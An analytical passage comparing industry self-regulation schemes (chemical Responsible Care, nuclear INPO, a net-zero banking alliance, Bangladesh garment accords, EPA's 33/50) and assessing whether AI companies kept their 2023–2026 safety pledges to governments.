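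The instrument was the share of a firm's toxic releases that federal air-pollution law already required it to control. A firm with a large share would have to clean up anyway, so the code's pollution requirements added little to its costs. Equipment that burns or absorbs fumes should not directly prevent explosions or falls.

After these adjustments, membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 per cent. For chemical leaks, fires, explosions and accidents linked to rules that the code covered, the estimated reduction was 5.75 per 100 plants, or 86 per cent.

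These two figures cannot both be right, because the code cannot have prevented more leaks and fires than accidents of every kind. Both estimates are also significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard, and the economists found no significant effect on fatal accidents. When they instead matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. The code may well have prevented some accidents, but probably fewer than the headline figure.

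Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast with pollution by comparing the costs and benefits to a company of each kind of improvement. An accident can destroy the company's own equipment and raise its insurance and legal bills. Better management can prevent some accidents without expensive new machinery, and workers have an obvious interest in helping. Reducing toxic releases often means redesigning production or installing treatment equipment, and because several of the chemicals were unregulated, a company might gain nothing from the expense. Most of the harm from those releases falls on people outside the company.

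Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that a company may need a safety code even when preventing accidents saves it money, because its senior managers may be overlooking the problem. Under Responsible Care, the chief executive had to sign an annual report and meet other chief executives at regional gatherings, and plants had to audit their own safety. These procedures could make managers notice a problem that it was already in their interest to fix.

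If this explanation is right, the members' advantage should shrink over time, since non-members would also gain from adopting better safety practices. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents from membership. They suggest that the code helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up. Their result would also make sense if the original estimate was too high. In their data, the share of regulated air pollutants did not predict which firms joined, so the instrument behind the accident result may not be reliable in every period.

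Legal enforcement is a competing explanation. Employers had to report serious accidents to the federal safety agency, which could inspect any plant and fine it, and Li and colleagues found fewer accidents at plants with previous fines and inspections. Many toxic releases, by contrast, were legal. Accidents therefore differed from pollution in both their cost to the company and how closely the government watched them. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would compare chemicals that are expensive to lose with equally regulated chemicals that cost a company nothing to release.

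### What auditors added from 2005

By 2002 the association had its own reasons to change the code. Laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the code's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, according to Vidovic and colleagues. Quality Digest reports that performance had levelled off in some areas, and that outsiders gave the programme so little recognition that some called for independent oversight. The members argued intensely over whether to let auditors in.

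They approved third-party certification in June 2002, and it became mandatory in 2005. Independent accredited firms audited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Every member had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

Researchers estimated the effect of certification by comparing the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at non-member plants over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected the whole industry. If emissions fell by 10 per cent in both groups, for example, the estimated effect would be zero.

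Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. In the study's 2013 draft, members' and non-members' emissions were declining at similar percentage rates. Because members had started with higher emissions, the gap between the two groups' averages still narrowed by about 58,000 pounds per plant after certification, which could be mistaken for an effect of the program. The draft did find signs of a larger reduction in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have taken time to work.

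Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities belonging to 566 firms over the same period. They found no significant effect of certification on the probability or severity of accidents. But serious accidents are rare, so a moderate improvement is hard to detect. In the paper's 2014 draft, which used a somewhat larger sample, members' plants had only 23 work-related accidents from 2005 to 2010. The accident result is therefore weaker evidence against certification than the emissions result.

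King and Lenox had hoped in 2000 that outside verification would help the code achieve its promise. The results were disappointing, and one likely reason is that auditors checked whether a company had procedures for setting goals, pursuing them and reviewing progress. The certificate required no particular level of emissions, so a plant with modest goals and orderly records could pass. The threat of expulsion was also weak, and by 2000 critics were questioning whether the association would ever use it.

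Similar audits have worked better elsewhere. The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. A review by Vidovic and colleagues describes two systematic studies in which plants certified to that standard reduced pollution more than others, although another study found no link between certification and lower emissions. The plants certified to ISO 14001 had sought the certificate themselves, whereas Responsible Care imposed one on every member, including reluctant ones. Inspection may help a company that already wants to improve, but the chemical industry's experience gives little reason to expect it to change a reluctant one when the standard sets no limit and failure carries no credible penalty.

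### What lasted

Responsible Care has lasted as a written code. It is still a condition of membership in the association, which added a security code in 2002 and new codes for product safety and process safety in 2012. But by 2002 the law required three-quarters of the original activities, so a member that carries them out today is largely doing what the government already requires.

Membership has held up too. In King and Lenox's data, it rose from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and the American Chemistry Council has more recently reported data from over 150 members. But companies also belong to the association for its lobbying, public relations and shared expertise, which they would lose if they left the code, so their continued membership may be weak evidence of a commitment to safety.

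Members have kept up the code's procedures, but its effect on safety is unclear. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) counts more than 2,000 third-party audits since 2004. It also reports that, since 2017, the most serious class of process safety events has fallen by 24 per cent and the employee injury rate by 26 per cent. The association says its members are three times as safe as the chemical business overall. These figures don't adjust for differences between members' plants and others, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from the code. Independent researchers have had trouble measuring this. When Li and colleagues asked for membership records covering 2002 to 2004, the association refused despite repeated calls and emails, so they had to assume that firms listed both before and after the gap had remained members throughout.

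Costly restraint is the hardest thing to test for, because the codes never set a pollution level at which a member had to stop production or close a plant. The nearest equivalent was paying for equipment to cut legal toxic releases. Companies that had promised "ongoing reduction" did no better on toxic releases overall than companies that had made no such promise.

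## What difference did a central body make in other industries?

The chemical association had the power to expel members but never used it. Nuclear power companies, banks and clothing brands set up central bodies with very different powers, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a voluntary scheme for toxic chemicals. The garment industry has two rows in the table because it had two rival schemes, only one of which trade unions could enforce.

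| Scheme | Staff | Monitoring | Sanctions | Government behind it | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, 1979 to now | About 360, including staff on loan | Site inspections and continuous data | Low grades shown to rival chief executives, dearer insurance, referral to the regulator | A regulator that can close plants | The whole scheme |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2021 to 2025 | A secretariat hosted by the UN | Banks' own reports | Removal from the list | None | Its guidance documents |
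| Bangladesh Accord, 2013 to now | Its own engineers | Inspections with published results | Arbitration against brands, lost orders for factories | Weak local inspection | Successor agreements |
| Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, 2013 to 2018 | Its own staff and approved inspectors | Inspections | Lost orders for factories | Weak local inspection | Repairs to factories |
| 33/50 programme, 1991 to 1995 | EPA officials | Firms' own reports | None | The EPA ran it | Nothing formal |

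### Nuclear power: inspectors, grades and a regulator

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the industry founded the non-profit Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of the industry's self-regulation after the accident, Rees judges it a surprising success.

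Rees's title comes from a speech by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The economists Taylor and Wolak (2012) explain why in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*. Electricity can come from other sources, so the public could decide to do without nuclear power after one bad accident. Banks face less of this threat because governments regard finance as essential.

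INPO has a large staff for the size of its industry. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied it as a possible model for oil companies, counted about 400 employees in 2010, including about 60 on long-term loan from utilities. That was six employees for each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. INPO's budget that year was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor, and each utility paid according to the number of reactors it owned. INPO matched industry salaries so that its inspectors would know as much as the people they inspected. By January 2026 it had 300 staff and about 60 more on loan, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

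INPO's board consists of utility chief executives. The founders had wanted outside directors, but Taylor and Wolak report that the industry might not have accepted such a board as legitimate. But INPO works only on safety and reliability and leaves policy to others. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for the oil industry and was also its main lobbyist. The National Commission concluded that lobbying had compromised the standards, which one industry representative called the "lowest common denominator".

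As of 2010, INPO inspected every site every two years. Each team of about twenty consisted of permanent inspectors, staff on loan for 18 to 24 months, and employees of other utilities who joined for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing the report. They watched operators in simulator exercises and examined maintenance, training and safety culture. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to aim only to satisfy them. Each plant had to document how it would fix the problems, and INPO followed up most closely with the weakest plants.

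INPO then graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 per cent of plants had a 1, 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Once a year, INPO's president showed the grades to the 26 utility chief executives in a private room. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Taylor and Wolak quote a chief executive from Rees's book who called this "management by embarrassment" and said that nobody wanted to look like a poor performer among his peers. Responsible Care had no equivalent at first because, as Nash describes in *Industry Codes of Practice*, only a hired consultant knew how each member was doing.

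The meetings seem to have changed what chief executives paid attention to. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told a reporter that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units and was less clear about two of its coal units. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that attendance at the session on plant evaluations was mandatory.

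INPO had first tried shaming more openly, by sending its reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of these reports and found their wording so tactful that he thought the inspectors were softening their criticism to avoid upsetting the chief executives. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive later said that this had made discussions more candid. But this confidentiality also means that the public cannot see the grades, so outsiders have to trust INPO's judgement.

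Grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insures plant owners against damage on their own sites, can read the grades at INPO's office and charges lower premiums for the plants with the best grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would get equivalent oversight, and the insurer's board would quickly discuss removing its cover. As of 2010, no utility had left INPO. An insurer can punish a careless utility without the careful ones changing what they do, whereas in the game worked through earlier, an honest company could punish a cheat only by dropping its own safety tests.

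INPO cannot close a plant, but it can take its concerns to the federal regulator, which can. The best-known case is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job, and a second evaluation a year later still found serious problems. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the company's chief executive and met him in private, but the next evaluation was also bad.

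According to the National Commission, INPO's concerns then prompted the regulator to order the plant shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan to restart it, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the plan and the company's management. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, and their successors made the changes INPO wanted.

Claims Journal attributed INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and to private peer review, not to federal authority or costly penalties. Peach Bottom is hard to reconcile with that explanation. INPO had inspectors, grades and peer pressure from the start, yet at least three years passed between the first reports and the dismissals, and management changed only after the government had closed the plant. Taylor and Wolak say that INPO pressed owners on several occasions to shut a plant, delay a restart or replace managers.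 Those would be cases of costly restraint, but Peach Bottom is the only one they describe.

### How much of the nuclear record belongs to INPO?

American reactors produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s and about 91 per cent in 2010. The risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island than before it, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. The country has had no comparable accident since. But it had a near miss in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor's steel lid. Years of INPO evaluations and federal inspections had not caught the damage.

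Taylor and Wolak give several reasons for the improvement besides INPO. The regulator changed its oversight after the accident. A research institute funded by the utilities developed common safety guidelines. The number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25, and some states began to reward plants financially for running more of the time. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but they could not do this for INPO because every nuclear utility belonged to it.

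Following much of INPO's advice also saves utilities money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Utilities therefore have their own reasons to follow advice that prevents shutdowns, just as chemical companies had their own reasons to prevent accidents.

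New reactor companies have been less willing to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Camacho found only one in INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the government would oversee small reactors. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

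Meanwhile the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is doing less of its own checking. Changes it adopted in 2025 and 2026, together with proposed changes to security inspections, cut routine reactor inspection hours by 38 per cent. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) gives improved industry performance as one reason, along with new technology, a law and a presidential order. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, who had earlier worked at INPO on loan from a utility, told Camacho that INPO's assessments were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

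The regulator can still close a plant, but with fewer inspections it will depend more on INPO to tell it when it should. INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, said in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026) that INPO had not been very transparent with the regulator thirteen years earlier but was much more transparent now.

### Banking: an alliance that members could leave for free

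Forty-three banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021. They promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, to set targets for 2030 within eighteen months of joining, and to report their progress every year. The UN Environment Programme's finance initiative provided the alliance's secretariat. Membership later passed 140.

The secretariat could check whether a bank had published its targets, but each bank calculated its own emissions. The heaviest penalty was removal from the list of members. A bank that left kept its licence and insurance, and could keep its climate targets.

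The threat of departures helped loosen the rules. In 2022 several American banks considered leaving their climate alliance over the stricter fossil-fuel criteria of Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign. The umbrella group for financial climate alliances then stopped requiring its members to take part in that campaign. In April 2025 the remaining banks voted to relax their central rule, which had required targets consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Triodos, a Dutch bank, left because it considered the new rule too weak.

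Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024, and the other five of the six largest American banks had left by 7 January 2025. The big Canadian banks and several Japanese ones left next, followed by HSBC, Barclays and UBS in the summer. The alliance suspended its work in August and announced on 3 October 2025 that it was closing.

The American banks left in the weeks between Donald Trump's election and his inauguration, and political pressure is the obvious explanation for the timing. Nineteen state attorneys general had demanded documents about the alliance from American banks in 2022, and Republicans in Congress argued that climate alliances might break competition law.

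But the alliance seems to have had little effect on lending even before then. The economists Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez used confidential European loan records to compare banks that had and had not made the commitment. They found no sign that signatories had cut lending more than other banks in the high-emission sectors the signatories had targeted. If that is right, the commitment was not changing lending in practice, even while its text and membership remained intact.

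A tougher alliance might not have survived either. Fining banks for lending to oil companies, or shutting them out of shared business, would have strengthened the complaint about competition law and might have driven the American banks out sooner. The alliance probably ended when it did because of politics, but its design let banks leave with few consequences.

### Garments: one scheme that unions could enforce and one they could not

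In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Foreign clothing companies set up two five-year schemes in response. Mostly European brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations. A group of mostly North American companies, including Gap and Walmart, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

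The Accord was a legally binding contract. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, which had a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. A union could take a brand to binding arbitration, and the unions brought two cases in 2016. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, most of which went towards repairing factories. The Alliance's companies had made their commitments to one another, so no union could enforce them.

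Each scheme sent engineers to check buildings for structural, fire and electrical hazards. By the autumn of 2014 the Accord had inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, while the Alliance had completed first inspections at 587 factories. The Accord reported that factories had made about 85 per cent of the required repairs by the spring of 2018, when its first term ended. The Alliance reported 93 per cent when it closed in December 2018.

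These figures do not mean that the Alliance did better. It had several more months, and its percentage left out the roughly 178 factories it had suspended, many for failing to make repairs. Hundreds of factories also supplied brands in both schemes, so the same new fire door could count towards both totals.

The similar figures do not show that legal force was useless either. The Accord's contract bound the brands, but factory owners had to make most of the repairs, and under either scheme an owner who refused could lose orders from every brand in the group at once. Factories that supplied neither group came under a government inspection programme, and their repairs went far more slowly. But many were smaller and poorer, so the lack of that threat is not the only possible reason for the difference.

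The legal contract made a clearer difference to what happened after five years. The Alliance closed on schedule, while the Accord's brands and unions extended their agreement in 2018. In 2020 they handed inspections in Bangladesh to a new council, which they run jointly with factory owners, and they signed further binding agreements in 2021 and 2023. Having unions as parties may have mattered as much as the arbitration clause, because the unions had a reason to seek renewal that the brands alone might have lacked.

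### Chemicals: the 33/50 programme and its missing baseline

In 1991 the EPA invited firms to cut their releases of seventeen toxic chemicals under its 33/50 programme. About 1,300 firms took part. The agency's staff recruited companies and publicly praised them for joining, but firms faced no penalty for missing their targets. Vidovic and colleagues note that the programme relied on firms to monitor themselves. National releases of the seventeen chemicals had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule.

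Economists still disagree about whether the programme caused any of this. Vidovic and colleagues list Khanna and Damon (1999), Innes and Sam (2008) and Bi and Khanna (2012) among the studies that found voluntary programmes effective. They contrast these with evaluations of 33/50 by Gamper-Rabindran (2006) and by Vidovic and Khanna (2007 and 2012), which did not.

The EPA measured progress from 1988, three years before it invited firms to join the programme, so firms could count cuts they had already made. Suppose a firm released 100 tonnes in 1988, 70 in 1991 and 50 in 1995. It would have met the 50 per cent target, but it would have made 30 of its 50 tonnes of cuts before the programme existed.

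The law accounts for another part of the decline. Two of the seventeen chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and firms had to phase them out whether or not they joined the programme. Suppose those two made up 12 of the 70 tonnes that the invented firm released in 1991, and the firm stopped releasing them by 1995. The programme could then account for at most 8 of the 20 tonnes the firm cut after 1991, or about 14 per cent of the 58 tonnes of other chemicals it released that year. If similar firms outside the programme also cut their other chemicals by 14 per cent, the programme achieved nothing. Gamper-Rabindran removed the two ozone-depleting chemicals from her analysis and found much less benefit than the national totals suggest.

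As with Responsible Care, the firms that joined also differed from those that did not, since large polluters under public pressure were more likely to join. Researchers have corrected for this in different ways and studied different industries and years. Khanna and Damon, for example, studied chemical firms in the programme's first three years. The national halving is therefore poor evidence that 33/50 worked, but the programme could still have had a smaller effect in some industries.

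Innes and Sam found that government inspectors visited participants less often afterwards, which suggests why firms might have kept a promise that carried no penalty. If firms expected fewer inspections, they were responding partly to the agency's enforcement of other laws. Most industry pledges have no such enforcement behind them.

### What the comparison can bear

These cases show that a staffed central body is not enough by itself. The banking alliance had a secretariat and 33/50 had a federal agency, but neither could penalize a firm for breaking its commitments, and researchers have struggled to find evidence that either scheme changed what firms did. These cases cannot show whether sanctions would work without staff, because every scheme with real sanctions also had inspectors.

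INPO has lasted longest, and it has had more support than any of the others, with expert staff, frequent inspections, an insurer and a regulator. But Taylor and Wolak point out that utilities in INPO's early years also had little to gain from taking more risk, because government set their electricity prices. They also lost little by sharing what they knew with utilities elsewhere. The banking alliance asked competitors to turn away profitable business. INPO might have failed if it had made the same demand, and the banking alliance might have collapsed even with better staffing.

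The two garment schemes are the closest comparison because they began in the same country and year after the same disaster, but they still differed in their brands, the role of unions and legal force. The nuclear, garment and chemical efforts also all began after deadly or frightening accidents, when companies had the most reason to cooperate, so their early years may be a poor guide to an industry that has not had such an accident.

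Nuclear power may soon provide a better test. If some start-ups run reactors outside INPO, researchers will be able to compare member and non-member plants under the same regulator for the first time. They will still have to separate the effect of membership from the effects of new reactor designs and inexperienced owners.

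## Have AI companies done what they pledged to governments?

Inspectors at nuclear plants and garment factories could report whether a company had done what it promised. Nobody had that job for the pledges AI companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024, so outside researchers have had to judge mostly from what the companies chose to disclose.

### Scoring the White House pledges of 2023

Wang and colleagues used their thirty yes-or-no indicators to score all sixteen signatories. They relied only on documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, seventeen months after the first seven signed. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, compared with about half if both had guessed at random, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The vague wording of the pledges was one main source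 of disagreement.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The published paper gives an average of 53.3 per cent in its results and 54 per cent in its abstract. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
| Report on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
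| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% |

The score for labelling is misleadingly high. Only eight of the sixteen companies made models that generate images, video or sound, but the other eight could still get the points. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. Apple, which did make such models, earned no points for labelling and only four in total.

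The first of the eight commitments was testing, mainly red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find out what harm it could do. Seven companies got credit for internal red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered all the risks named in the pledge, such as weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. The companies also promised to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse. Only Google and Inflection got credit for this, by identifying their teams and showing that the teams had adequate resources or real authority.

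Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper's results section gives the average for this commitment as 22.9 per cent instead of 17 per cent. The whole difference comes from Palantir. The text counts it among the zeros, but the score table in the longer version by Wang and colleagues gives it full marks. Protecting model weights had the lowest average of any commitment, whichever figure is used.

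A zero means there was no adequate public evidence of compliance, not a proven breach. Adobe, for example, said that it red-teamed Firefly, its image generator, but got no credit because it did not make clear which risks it had tested for. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to score 67 per cent on the commitment to protect weights, so other companies could probably have said more without making their weights easier to steal.

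Some zeros may not reflect broken promises. The first seven companies limited their pledges to models more powerful than any then on the market. A signatory that never built such a model could have done nothing and still kept its word. The September 2023 version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

A point does not prove that a company did the work carefully either. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signing, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release.

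The two assessments also differ on bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, which the pledge was meant to cover. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment. Either the company had widened its programme by the end of 2024 or the two assessments used different standards. Stein-Perlman thought the pledge was worded so loosely that a bounty excluding many of a model's flaws could arguably still comply.

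The scores also cannot show what companies would have done without the pledge. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, for instance, but a company that wants to sell a model will do that anyway. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it lacks a baseline, as did the early claims for the 33/50 programme. The pledge may have made some companies more open. Google and Salesforce published updates on their progress, and Anthropic set up a web page listing what it has done to meet each commitment.

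After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen companies whether they would stick to the pledges (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some said explicitly that they would. Inflection said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the companies' pledges. The text and membership of the 2023 commitments therefore survived, at least formally, while the practices companies disclosed covered about half of what the researchers looked for. There is no result for costly restraint, because none of the thirty indicators measures whether a company delayed or withheld a model.

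### Does the Frontier Model Forum make a difference?

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for developers of the most advanced AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the month they signed the White House commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies.

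The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing these companies have to a central body. It has an executive director and research staff. Its job notice for a *Director of Programs* describes a manager who would supervise those researchers, publish technical reports and organise workshops and working groups. The Forum also gives research grants through its AI Safety Fund, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement for members to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Its announcements from April 2024 to February 2026 mention no inspections of members and no penalties. In this respect it resembles the chemical association of the 1990s.

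Some of the Forum's most relevant work came too late to explain the scores. The researchers stopped collecting evidence in December 2024, and the information-sharing agreement and the report series on safety frameworks date from spring 2025.

Companies also earned points simply for belonging to the Forum. In the score sheets of Wang and colleagues, Amazon and Anthropic each got two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a forum that shares information on risks, with Forum membership as the only evidence. Two points out of thirty are worth 6.7 percentage points. Even if all six members gained that much and no other company did, these points would account for only a fifth of the gap.

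Much of the rest may reflect which companies join. All six members develop advanced models, and the pledges suit such companies best. Wang and colleagues point out that a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly doesn't develop models. Large developers are also likely to have more staff to test models and write up the results, whether or not they belong to an association.

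The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. The same six companies, the Forum's members, account for the July group's higher average. The seventh, Inflection, did not join the Forum and scored 36.7 per cent, which is below the September average. One company is too few to show that the Forum mattered more than the date of signing, but Inflection's score does not support the idea that signing early made a company more conscientious. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the pledges better.

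Amazon and Meta joined the Forum ten months after its founders, so a researcher could test the Forum's effect by comparing how much the two companies' disclosures improved after May 2024 with how much the founders' improved over the same months. This would require more than one round of scores. Economists used the same method to study auditing in the chemical industry.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

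One promise companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 is much easier to check. Each was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR's December 2025 list of companies with published frameworks, compiled ten months after the deadline, included ten of the first sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. It did not include the other six, which were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The list also included Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the first sixteen signatories.

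Ten companies published a framework, whether on time or late, so fewer may have met the deadline. The *International AI Safety Report*'s November 2025 update dated over half of the frameworks it counted to that year, and a company that published in June would have been four months late.

The pledge cannot have prompted every framework, since the first appeared eight months before the summit. But companies published a rush of new ones in the year of the deadline, as one would expect if the deadline worked. California was also preparing its law on frameworks in 2025, so some companies may have been getting ready for that instead.

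All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published a framework, compared with four of the ten other signatories. As with the White House scores, this comparison calls for caution, because Forum members were the companies most likely to have the staff to write such a document and customers who would ask for one.

Companies that signed the Seoul pledge promised to publish a framework by a set date. Ten months after that date, more than a third of them still had none on METR's list. The pledge's clear wording made this failure visible but gave those companies no reason to publish. Publishing is also the easier part of the pledge. Some companies have since revised their frameworks, but it is harder to tell whether they follow them when that means delaying a product.

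### The 2024 election accord

In February 2024, technology companies promised to work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* counts 27 signatories. They included AI developers such as OpenAI and Google, as well as the social media platforms TikTok and X and the chip designer Arm. Their eight commitments included detecting and labeling deceptive content, educating voters and being open with the public about their efforts. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, warned that the accord did not require companies to report their progress and set no benchmarks for measuring it.

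A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed what the companies had reported on three occasions. In May 2024 Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to ask what they had done, and 85 per cent gave him some information. The accord's website published progress updates in September, but fewer than half of the companies had sent one. In December the Brennan Center asked all 27 companies, and 12 replied.

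Companies may have answered the senator more readily because he could help write laws about them. But he also asked six months before the American election. By December the election had passed, and the promise had lost most of its purpose. It is therefore impossible to tell from the figures how much of the difference came from who asked and how much from when.

Across the three occasions, companies that replied addressed an average of 66.4 per cent of the eight commitments, or about five. Six companies responded every time: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Many of the answers were too general to assess. X, for example, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts at manipulation but named no specific measures.

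The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that each commitment was rated "met", "partially met" or "not met", and that companies that gave no information were also rated "not met". Companies that had not submitted a report received 65.5 per cent of the "not met" ratings. As with the White House scores, a bad rating often meant that a company had not provided information.

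Google's ratings depended heavily on how it worded its answers, and its conduct had not necessarily changed between its two reports. In its update for the accord's website, the company wrote that it supported media literacy, and the Brennan Center rated its commitment to public education as partially met. In its letter to Warner, Google described election information panels, a €25 million investment and support for fact-checkers, and the Center rated the same commitment as met.

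The reviewers accepted every claim as true because they had no way to check. The accord gave no one the right to audit the companies. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024, but this doesn't show that the companies kept their pledges, because deceptive content might have failed to sway voters whatever the companies did.

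The institute's December request also asked companies that had signed the 2023 White House pledges about those pledges. The collected replies open with an email from Amazon's Schrantz (2025). Google responds to the White House commitments one by one. Under the promise to share information about risks with companies and governments, it lists its signature on the Seoul pledge. Under the promise to test models, it describes its own red-teaming, but only after a $10 million fund for outside research. The signature and the fund are real, but neither is quite what Google had promised, so counting the items it lists would overstate what it had done.

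### The White House Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the Trump administration's new term for AI. It begins from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. As Infosecurity Magazine describes them, its four layers of control require a company to do the following:

1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other computer systems.
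2. Give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and to see that the company fixes what they find.

The accord names nobody to enforce it and states no penalty for a company that skips a layer. It says that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law later. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the president called the standards "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves.

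On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reported that nothing the government had released gave the task force an enforcement role.

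MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes an interview in which Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, suggested a stronger arrangement. Outside auditors could report to company boards, while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action. He said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work. The ideas were under discussion, and he pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, not to a penalty in the accord.

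Members of the task force met representatives of all six companies on 3 December 2026. The White House announced the dates afterwards, and CNA reported them.

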